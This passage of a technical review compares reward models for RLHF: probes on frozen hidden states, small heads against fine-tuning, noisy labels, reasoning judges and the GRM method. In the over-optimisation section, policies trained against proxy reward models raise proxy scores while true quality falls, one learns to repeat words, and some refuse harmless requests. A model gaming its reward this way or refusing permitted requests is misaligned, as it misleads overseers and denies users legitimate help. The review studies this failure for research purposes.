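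How much human preference can be read from hidden states may depend on the training method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three instruction-tuned models and probed every layer. Direct preference optimisation made preferred and rejected responses harder to separate linearly in Llama and Qwen, while another method, KTO, made them easier to separate. The preference labels came from UltraFeedback, where an AI model assigned them.

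Both studies found the clearest signal before the last layer. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe of Qwen 3 0.6B improved steeply through the early layers, peaked around layer 15 of 28, then levelled off or declined slightly. Sinha and colleagues found peaks somewhat before or after the middle. The standard reward head reads the final layer, so it may miss some of the preference signal in earlier layers. Kirin also read only the end of each loop.

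The effect of model size is less clear. Gemma, with four billion parameters, did no better on HH-RLHF than Qwen with 0.6 billion, but the models also differ in design and training data. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) probed 50 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Each model acted as a judge and saw both answers in one prompt, so its hidden states could reflect a direct comparison. Averaged over the benchmarks, probes reached 65% on the weakest quarter of the judges and about 73% on the strongest quarter, which suggests that better models have more readable features. On HH-RLHF, the probes averaged only 55.5%, below the 58.2% that the judges achieved by stating a verdict with the answers shown in both orders.

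### What accuracy is possible on HH-RLHF

Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that their probes are close to the limit, because annotators agree on about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. That figure comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper on the dataset, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who supplied the labels, not the rate at which those crowdworkers agreed with each other.

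A model can agree with a labeller more often than two labellers agree with each other. Suppose a share q of labellers would choose the more popular reply in a pair. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², but a model that always picks the popular reply matches a single labeller with probability q. If q is the same for every pair, 63% agreement implies q ≈ 0.755, so the best possible accuracy is about 76%. If labellers are instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, agreement is still 63%, and so is the best possible accuracy. Based on the agreement rate alone, the ceiling on accuracy is therefore between 63% and 76%. The ceiling could be higher if crowdworkers share habits that the researchers lack, because a model can learn those habits.

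Anthropic's results suggest that the ceiling is above 63%. On the sample of about 320 pairs used to measure agreement, its largest fine-tuned preference model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. The model's accuracy was several points higher on the full test set than on that sample. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes similarly reached 75.6% on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbots, although the human annotators agreed only 64.6% of the time. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) quote 80% human agreement for the same dataset. The two agreement rates probably differ in how ties were counted, which is another reason to be careful about using such rates as limits on accuracy.

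Fine-tuned reward models provide a second comparison. In *RLTHF* (2025), a trained model agreed with 75% of HH-RLHF's labels, although this may include pairs that the model had trained on. On other human-labelled data, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement between 71.0% and 81.2% for three of its reward models. *DualEval* (2026) reports 74.2% for a proprietary reward model and 59.6% for a public one on general chat prompts. A linear probe at 61.5% is thus well below the best fine-tuned models but within the range of reward models that people use.

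### Noisy labels, missing information or nonlinear structure

Noisy labels certainly account for some of the shortfall. If one label in four were a random error, a probe that was right about 73% of pairs would score only 61.5%. *RLTHF* provides some evidence that many labels are wrong. It reversed the labels that conflicted with its model's predictions and trained a chatbot on the result by direct preference optimisation. The chatbot's win rate against its starting point was 55.7%, compared with 51.0% using the original labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels in several datasets and found that reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than those trained on most of the others, which suggests that HH-RLHF was already noisier. It also found that HH-RLHF's paired responses are unusually similar, so some pairs may be hard to separate even with perfect labels.

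Some labelling errors are also biased in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) studied ratings of harmful content and found that less consistent annotators gave more lenient ratings. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A reward head would learn this kind of bias as if it were a preference, and its accuracy on similarly labelled test data would not reveal the error.

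Kirin's nonlinear network did better than the linear probe on the same labels by 3.3 points, a difference that noise cannot explain. Part of it came from compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers, which also helped the linear probe. When both used the compressed input, the network still led by 2.3 points (1.5 to 3.1). Ouro's hidden states therefore contain some preference information that a linear probe cannot read.

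HH-RLHF's design may contribute to this. In some conversations, crowdworkers wanted help and chose the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers, and the less harmful reply counts as preferred. Anthropic's researchers note that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on the harmful prompts, but it is a poor answer to a request for a recipe. As with requests for long and short answers, a linear head can handle both cases only if the backbone already combines the request with the reply. Fitting a separate head to each kind of conversation would show how much accuracy a single head loses.

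Showing that hidden states lack information is harder, because a probe may fail through its own limitations. Kirin's pooling may account for some of the loss. Galatolo and Beloucif found that averaging over the prompt as well as the reply made preferred and rejected responses indistinguishable in their plots. Kirin's average over the last 384 tokens often includes earlier parts of the conversation, which may be why 32,000 training pairs gave no better accuracy than Galatolo and Beloucif got from Llama with 500. Fine-tuning Ouro on the same 32,000 pairs would show how much accuracy remains to be gained. A larger probe that reads every token's hidden state could then help distinguish information the backbone lacks from information lost in averaging.

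### Correctness is easier to read than preference

Probes do much better when the question has a definite answer. Maiya and colleagues asked models to compare two texts and completed the prompt twice, once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They then fitted probes to the differences between the two hidden states at the last token. For some probes, they used no labels and took the direction along which the differences varied most.

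With Llama 3.1 70B, these unlabelled probes had an F1 score of 0.98 to 0.99 when choosing the sensible ending of a short story (F1 is close to accuracy when both answers are equally common). They scored 0.95 on another common-sense test and 0.78 on a third, which concerned cause and time. On human ratings of news summaries and stories for qualities such as coherence, they scored between 0.70 and 0.77. SWIFT, which scores mathematical reasoning from hidden states, classifies it as correct or incorrect with roughly 80% accuracy.

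The probes reached about 0.8 on overall preference in MT-Bench, higher than on coherence and similar qualities, so naming a specific criterion does not by itself make a judgement easy to read from hidden states. For MT-Bench, Maiya and colleagues used the majority vote of several people as the label, which removes some noise, and the benchmark includes chatbots of very different quality. The labels and the difficulty of the pairs seem to matter as much as how specific the criterion is.

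Fully trained reward models are also more accurate on mathematics. The two models in *DualEval* predicted the human winner on 87.5% and 70.8% of mathematics prompts, 11 to 13 percentage points better than on general chat. Overall preference is therefore difficult to predict with fully trained models as well as from frozen features.

### Readable information and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that some information can be extracted from the hidden states, but the model may not use it. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked five models which HH-RLHF reply was better, the models were right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Probes on models from the same families found a signal that did not appear in these answers.

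To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard test by Elazar and co-workers, in which researchers remove the direction that a probe found and measure how the model's behaviour changes. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed a direction for answer length, the judges lost their bias towards longer answers, but their agreement with human labels did not change. They also replaced hidden states partway through the network. This could reverse a verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict became directly readable only at about 91%. The layer where a verdict became reversible did not predict how much a probe would improve on that judge. They conclude that preference is readable and that the hidden states influence the verdict,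 but they leave open whether the judges use the preference information that the probes found.

How well a probe can read information from hidden states can differ from how much that information affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something similar in a language model with a probe for truthfulness. The features most closely aligned with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Removing features chosen for both alignment and strength of activation changed the answers nearly three times as often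 as removing features chosen for alignment alone.

A reward head can work even if the backbone never uses the information the head reads, because the head does the scoring. It matters more to a developer whether the head reads preference or something that accompanies it. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes reached 84.6% accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial pairs make the worse answer look better. Accuracy fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On RewardBench 2, length alone predicted the human choice 96% of the time, so a head could score very well without recognising a good answer.

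## Frozen heads against other reward models when labels are few or noisy

Good preference labels are expensive, and people often disagree about them. Whether freezing the backbone helps or hurts may therefore depend on how many labels a developer has and how many are wrong. Sun and colleagues varied both in *Reusing Embeddings*.

### Small heads on stored embeddings

Sun and colleagues took 40,000 prompts from each of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collections. Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B each wrote ten responses to every prompt. A gold reward model, not a person, labeled the preferred response in each training pair. The researchers then added errors to these labels, mostly in pairs with similar gold scores, at rates of about 5%, 30%, 40% and 45%. The training sets ranged from 500 to 10,000 pairs.

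Sun and colleagues used a frozen Gemma-2B to turn every response into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, whichever model had written it. They fitted two kinds of head to these embeddings: a three-layer network with fewer than 0.6 million weights, and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. They compared these heads with a GPT-2 reward model and a Gemma-2B reward model trained with LoRA. On 10,000 samples, the trees took 8 seconds on a CPU, compared with 28 for the network. On a GPU, GPT-2 took about 15 minutes and the LoRA-trained Gemma-2B took 79.

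The heads beat GPT-2 in every condition, but this is weak evidence about the effect of freezing, because their backbone was larger and newer. The comparison with the fine-tuned Gemma-2B is fairer. The heads did as well or better when labels were noisy or scarce, and on the Harmless prompts they kept up with it in every condition. On the Helpful prompts, the fine-tuned model gained more from extra labels and cleaner ones, so the heads fell behind.

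Harmlessness may be easier because a refusal is often enough. Other experiments suggest that safety judgements are robust to label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting a quarter of the labels lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. Its accuracy on the safety pairs stayed above 74% in every condition except fully random labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) fitted small networks to a frozen, preference-trained backbone after flipping some labels. With ordinary training, the scores explained 64% of the variance in the severity of harm but only 9% of the variance in helpfulness, although part of that gap would probably remain with clean labels.

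Because the heads train quickly, Sun and colleagues could also reproduce earlier work on ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models. They trained 12,000 models in about 22 hours on one CPU server. At 79 minutes each, the same number of LoRA runs would take almost two years on a single GPU. Averaging ten heads improved the results, more for trees than for networks, and the benefit was smaller when only 5% of labels were wrong.

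The accuracy results may not carry over to human labels. A gold model's preferences never form a cycle, and the errors added to its labels depend only on how close the two scores are. Human errors can be consistently biased in one direction, and collecting more labels does not average out that bias.

### Why noise and scarcity favour small heads

Statisticians divide a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because no setting of the trainable weights fits the truth. Variance is the error from fitting one particular sample of labels, including its mistakes. A frozen head usually has less variance than a fine-tuned model, but more bias if its features lack something that people care about.

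Noisy labels have much the same effect as fewer labels. If each label is wrong independently with probability e, the average signal towards the right answer shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the random variation stays about the same. So n labels are roughly equivalent to n(1 − 2e)² correct ones. 10,000 pairs are equivalent to about 8,100 clean pairs at a 5% error rate, 1,600 at 30% and 100 at 45%. The rule is rough for Sun and colleagues' data, where the errors fall mostly on close pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect with 300,000 comparisons, of which 33.6% had flipped labels. The trend from clean labels persisted, but the paper's theory predicts it only with more comparisons.

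An invented example shows how the ranking can reverse. Let m be the equivalent number of clean pairs, and suppose the errors are

frozen head: 0.10 + 50/m

fine-tuned model: 0.04 + 200/m.

The head and fine-tuning perform equally well at m = 2,500, which takes about 3,100 pairs at a 5% error rate, 15,600 at 30% and 250,000 at 45%. With 10,000 pairs, fine-tuning would therefore win only at the lowest of these error rates, much as on the Helpful prompts. If the features contained all the relevant information, both constants would be 0.04 and the head would never fall behind.

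The number of trainable weights is only a rough guide to variance, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and a short run moves them little. A small head can also fail without overfitting. After three epochs on 8,000 pairs, the million-weight head in *OR Else* ranked only 60% to 61% of its own training pairs correctly. More labels of the same kind would probably not have fixed that. The cause may have been the 4-bit backbone, the use of a single token's hidden state or the short training.

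### A comparison that starts from human labels

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, started from 1,000 human-labelled pairs and used one backbone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for every method. The pairs came from HH-RLHF or from TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. To enlarge each set, the researchers had the backbone write more responses and an existing reward model rank them. Each trained model then chose the best of 16 new responses, and a separate gold model scored the choice:

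| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Small network on frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, original pairs | 1.49 | 1.28 | 1.43 |
| HH-RLHF, enlarged eightfold | 1.93 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| TL;DR, original pairs | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| TL;DR, enlarged eightfold | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

With 1,000 pairs, the frozen head was close to full fine-tuning on HH-RLHF and ahead of it on TL;DR. Full fine-tuning led on both with more data, which fits Sun and colleagues' results. But LoRA has fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning yet did worse in all four rows, so a bias-variance tradeoff based on weight counts cannot explain the whole ranking.

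Tao and colleagues also enlarged the data without writing any text. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each embedding to 16 numbers and rebuilds it, then added a little noise to the compressed versions to make new training pairs. With eight times the data, the frozen head scored 2.20 on HH-RLHF and 1.48 on TL;DR, better than full fine-tuning on the enlarged text sets. The backbone had not changed, so much of the original head's shortfall came from failing to use its features well with 1,000 pairs.

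The choice of comparisons also matters. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trains its linear head without human labels, by comparing captions and images with deliberately altered versions of them. With the same number of pairs, the head learned more from these comparisons than from a curated preference dataset.

### SparseRM

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. It counted how often each direction was active on preferred and on rejected responses, then kept the 128 directions most skewed towards each kind. The head receives the dot products of the last token's hidden state with these 256 directions. It has 0.13 million trainable weights, not counting the autoencoder,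 compared with 39 to 108 million for the LoRA-trained competitors.

The backbone really was frozen, and each training set had about 1,000 pairs. With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM beat all four fine-tuned competitors on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and most of them on two safety datasets. Simpler inputs did almost as well:

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
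| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The results therefore come mostly from the backbone's features rather than the autoencoder. These tasks are also easier than judging overall preference. The paper's extended version, *SparseRM* (2025), lists meanings for some of the directions chosen for TruthfulQA, including "Negation or disagreement". Correct answers to questions about misconceptions often contain a denial, so a head could score well partly by recognising denials.

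Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions matter more when the head filters a model's own responses to make training data. Models trained on data filtered by SparseRM scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained on data filtered by the head on whole hidden states. They attribute the difference to better handling of distribution shift. But the safety tests had 1,000 examples each, so every score has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points, and the difference may be due to chance.

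### Direct Preference Heads

*Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) added a reward head to a language model so that the same model could write several answers and pick the best. Its main experiment trained a 551-million-parameter model and its head together, without freezing the backbone, for 23,040 steps of 64 pairs, or about 1.5 million pairs including repeats. Choosing answers by the head's score rather than the model's own probabilities raised the average from 72.7 to 75.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and from 61.6% to 62.5% on RACE, a reading-comprehension test.

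A smaller experiment did freeze the backbone. It used four Qwen1.5 models and trained only the head and a small network that transforms the last token's hidden state. The results for the two larger models were:

| Task | 1.8B base: own probabilities | 1.8B base: frozen head | 1.8B chat: own probabilities | 1.8B chat: frozen head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 47.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 | 62.4 |
| Common sense | 62.5 | 51.6 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
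| RACE | 68.1 | 46.6 | 67.5 | 53.3 |

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suggest that the frozen hidden states lack rich enough features for reading comprehension. But the base model's own probabilities are higher for the right answer on RACE 68% of the time, so the frozen model does compute much of the relevant information. Much of that information may be missing from the answer's last token, which is the only one the head uses, whereas the probabilities draw on every token. Scarce labels are an unlikely cause, since the training setup was the same as in the main experiment. Many of the pairs set a benchmark's correct answer against a wrong one, so the study tests judgements of correctness more than human preference.

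### What one forward pass can check

A generative reward model, or reasoning judge, writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict or score. This lets it carry out sequences of computations that may be too long for a head on a single forward pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) argues that a transformer's depth limits how many computations it can do one after another, and that writing T intermediate steps raises the limit to T.

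*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a bound on accuracy. A procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times can do no better on a task than the best constant-depth circuit, however the transformer was trained. The paper's main test resembles following five cups through a long series of shuffles and reporting which of 60 possible arrangements they end in. Small transformers that wrote down the arrangement as they went solved every length tested. Without the written steps, accuracy collapsed as the series grew too long for the model's depth.

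Suppose a prompt lists 100 shuffles and two responses each state only a final arrangement. Choosing between them requires following the shuffles, so a reward head may have to guess. If a response also shows every intermediate arrangement, a model can check the steps in parallel, and one pass may be enough. So bare answers to multi-step problems should be the hardest for a head to score. The theorem describes what happens as problems grow but does not predict the length at which a particular model fails.

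The same limit applies to fine-tuned reward models that score in one pass, because training does not add layers.

### Single-pass scores against reasoning judges

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on the same 43,201 training prompts and the same backbone, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its scalar model has a linear head on a fine-tuned backbone, so the comparison tests single-pass scoring, not freezing. Its judge writes criteria and an evaluation of each response, then scores them from 0 to 10. A hybrid, LatentRM, writes similar reasoning and applies a linear head to the hidden states that follow it. The first row shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. The other rows show accuracy on benchmarks outside the training data.

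| Test | Scalar model | Reasoning judge | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training sources (τ) | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.712 |
| RM-Bench, average | 75.7% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 71.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 71.9% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| PPE Correctness, average | 65.8% | 64.0% | 72.1% |
| PPE Correctness, mathematics | 76.1% | 85.6% | 92.7% |
| PPE Correctness, instruction-following | 64.1% | 52.3% | 55.4% |

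The scalar model ranked familiar data better than the judge did. On unfamiliar data, the judge's advantage was mostly in mathematics, where checking an answer often takes several steps. Its advantage on chat was small, and it did worse than the scalar model overall on PPE Correctness. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the judge received all the candidate responses together while the scalar model scored each one alone. Each result also comes from a single training run.

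LatentRM's results suggest that a linear head is not the main weakness of scalar reward models, because the head does better when the model has first written out its reasoning. The same approach could work with a frozen backbone, which would write an assessment before a new head scored its hidden states, but Lee and colleagues trained both the backbone and the head.

Reasoning judges can also learn from fairly few preference labels. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge trained on about 6,000 examples beat a Bradley–Terry reward model by 8% on RM-Bench. However, the judge had also first learned from an existing reasoning model's long chains of reasoning, whereas a Bradley–Terry model learns only which response won.

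The main drawback of such judges is the amount of computation they need. A small head on stored embeddings can score a million responses in about a minute, while a judge that wrote 1,000 tokens about each response would have to generate a billion tokens. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by combining quick scores and written reasoning in one model, and warns that long reasoning can also lead to overthinking.

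Judges are not reliably better on matters of taste either. *RMGAP* (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adapt to different style preferences. Scalar models had the best balance of accuracy and consistency, and generative models did much worse on writing tasks. But even the best scalar model reached only 65.9% on reasoning prompts, about 7 points below its scores on chat and safety.

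## Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

Freezing a backbone preserves its general-purpose features but gives up any accuracy that fine-tuning would have added. The main evidence that freezing can be the better choice comes from research on images, where it is often more accurate than fine-tuning when the test data look very different from the training data.

### How a random head distorts features

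Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain feature distortion with a network of two linear layers. The first layer, B, turns an input x into features, and a linear head v turns the features into a prediction, v·Bx. Training minimises the squared error. For one example with correct answer y, each small step of gradient descent changes B by a multiple of

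(y − v·Bx) v xᵀ.

That step changes the features of another input u in proportion to x·u. If u is orthogonal to every training input, its features never change, but the head, which applies to all inputs, still does.

A small example shows the damage. Suppose the input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the pretrained backbone computes one feature, x₁ + x₂. The correct answer is always twice that feature. The only training input is (1, 0), with the answer 2. A head on the frozen feature learns the weight v = 2, which gives the correct answer for every input.

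Fine-tuning can also change the feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which starts with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head starts at v = 0. The training input has x₂ = 0, so training never changes b₂. It raises v and b₁ together until vb₁ = 2. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its initial value of 1, so training ends at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The fine-tuned model is right about (1, 0) but predicts 1.25 for (0, 1), where the answer is 2. The prediction is too low because v was fitted together with the larger b₁, while b₂ is still 1.

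Stopping early would not help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the pretrained features are good enough and the test inputs vary in directions that the training inputs don't, fine-tuning from a random head has a substantial error on the test inputs throughout training. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the frozen head's error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. In the same theory, fine-tuning has an advantage on familiar inputs when no head can fit the training data with the original features, because it can change the features until one does.

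Their remedy is to fit the head on frozen features first and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, the head would start fine-tuning at v = 2, so the error would be zero and no weights would change. A reward model's weights would still change somewhat, because the Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero. But its head would start much closer to a good one than the random head most reward models start with.

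### Results for image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers, with ten shifts between training and test data. One classifier learned from sketches and had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings. Another learned from satellite images of North America and had to classify images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
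|---|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Frozen head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The frozen head beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets that other researchers had built to closely replicate the training data. The training sets ranged from 20,000 images to more than a million, so small training sets do not explain the result. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning, it reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for frozen heads chosen in the same way.

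The direct measurement of distortion is less decisive. On a dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the simplified theory some unfamiliar inputs do not move at all. Fitting the head before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001.

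Freezing also did worse than fine-tuning when the theory's conditions didn't hold. With a weaker pretrained model on the animal dataset, fine-tuning scored 71% under shift and the frozen head scored 66%. So the argument applies to preferences only if a language model's original features already separate preferred responses from rejected ones well.

### A frozen head on Gemma-2B

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested this on preferences. They trained two reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets, keeping the backbone frozen in one and fine-tuning it with LoRA in the other. They evaluated both on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two unfamiliar test sets, MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty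 and harmlessness. The table also includes their method, GRM, which fine-tunes the backbone with an extra loss.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
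| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The frozen head was more accurate on both unfamiliar sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, than on Unified-Feedback, but this partly reflects how hard each set is. The fine-tuned model's lead over the frozen head on each test is a fairer measure. With 400,000 pairs, the lead was 8.3 points on Unified-Feedback, 7.0 on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it was 4.9, 1.7 and 0.9. Freezing reduced accuracy less on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, but the fine-tuned model was more accurate on every test. Stable accuracy is not enough to recommend a reward head, since random guessing would also be about as accurate on unfamiliar text as on familiar text.

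The frozen head did better than the fine-tuned model only with 8,000 pairs, when it scored 3.7 points higher on HHH-Alignment and tied on MT-Bench. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues attribute this to a random head distorting the features during fine-tuning, and say that enough data can outweigh the damage. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by fitting the head before fine-tuning, and ordinary overfitting to 8,000 pairs could produce the same result. HHH-Alignment also has only 221 comparisons, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points.

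The frozen model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback rose by only 1.6 points between 8,000 and 400,000 pairs, while the fine-tuned model's rose by 6.0, so a shortage of labels was not what limited the frozen model. The main text describes the frozen model's head as nonlinear, but an appendix lists a linear head for all the baselines. If the head was nonlinear, its simplicity is a less likely explanation for the plateau. Poor training may have contributed. Yang and colleagues report a single learning rate, 0.00001, for all these reward models, which is typical for adjusting a pretrained network but may be too low for a new head.

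### Fine-tuning without losing the original features

GRM tries to combine the benefits of freezing and fine-tuning. It keeps the language model's original output layer, which predicts the next token, alongside the new reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimises

(1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss − α log σ(β log π(y_chosen | x)),

where π(y_chosen | x) is the probability that the language model gives to the preferred response. The default settings are α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. If fine-tuning makes the hidden states less useful for writing the preferred responses, the second term grows. The loss does not hold the hidden states at their original values, so they can still adapt to the preference data.

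Yang and colleagues motivate the extra term by considering a reward model trained against a policy that is optimized for high scores under a KL penalty. Substituting the known formula for the ideal policy leads to the Bradley–Terry loss plus text-generation losses. They then drop the formula's link between the reward and the policy and use a separate output layer to generate the text, so the derivation suggests the method but does not guarantee that it works.

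GRM trained on 40,000 pairs was more accurate on both unfamiliar sets than ordinary fine-tuning on 400,000 pairs. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral backbone, a version of GRM with a linear head raised the RewardBench average from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 pairs and from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000. Removing the extra term or making it ten times stronger reduced accuracy on unfamiliar data.

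Some of GRM's benefit may come from training to generate the preferred responses, as well as from preserving old features. Yang and colleagues also applied the text-generation loss to web pages, papers and books instead of preferred responses. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as GRM. With 40,000, it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 78.7% for GRM.

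### Optimising against GRM

Yang and colleagues also tested whether better accuracy under shift protects against over-optimisation. They trained proxies on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold model, a Mistral reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. For best-of-n, they selected from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the seven-billion-parameter proxies, the average gold score rose from zero to about 1.5 for GRM's selections, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary proxy's. For some of the ordinary proxies, gold scores levelled off or fell at the largest values of n while proxy scores kept rising.

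The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, where Gemma-2B was trained against each proxy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, with no KL penalty. Gold scores began to fall early in training under the ordinary proxies while proxy scores rose, whereas both rose under GRM. A policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models came to repeat the same words, and some other policies refused harmless requests.

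On 100 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with GRM over the one trained with an ordinary reward model by 68% to 27% when the proxies used Gemma, and by 73% to 21% when they used Mistral. GRM also kept its advantage when a quarter of the training labels were randomly flipped. However, the gold model was trained on the same collection that supplied the proxies' training prompts, so it is not a fully independent check.

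None of these runs used the frozen head, so they are evidence for adapting features while protecting them, not for freezing them. Because the runs had no KL penalty, they probably also overstate how badly an ordinary reward model would fail in practice.

### The result depends on the backbone

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with two larger Llama models, again using 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. Its frozen version kept the backbone's features fixed and trained only nonlinear components. A third version used Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss.

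| Backbone | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Frozen | 66.6% | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text-generation loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuned | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Frozen | 63.0% | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Text-generation loss | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |

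On the larger model, freezing lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on familiar data and raised it by 0.8 and 1.5 points on the unfamiliar sets. These gains are small enough to be chance, but Yang and colleagues' frozen head had scored well below the unfrozen model with this many labels. On the smaller model, freezing lowered accuracy on every set, by as much as 8.6 points. The text-generation loss also raised accuracy on the larger model and lowered it on the smaller one, so GRM's success on Gemma and Mistral does not extend to every backbone.

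The larger model probably has better features, which would fit Kumar and colleagues' theory. But both backbones are instruction-tuned, so earlier preference training may have produced some of the features the frozen heads use. On RewardBench, the frozen heads with both backbones did better than the fine-tuned models on safety but worse on reasoning. The safety advantage was unreliable, because the smaller frozen model scored only 63.5% on the harmlessness questions in HHH-Alignment, compared with 79.8% for the fine-tuned one.

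Wang, Gan and colleagues also report win rates after PPO. The reward model labelled "Freeze" in that comparison is a judge that takes two responses together as input, and only its embedding parameters, which convert tokens into vectors, were kept fixed. Its result therefore does not show how a policy behaves when trained against a small head on frozen features.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

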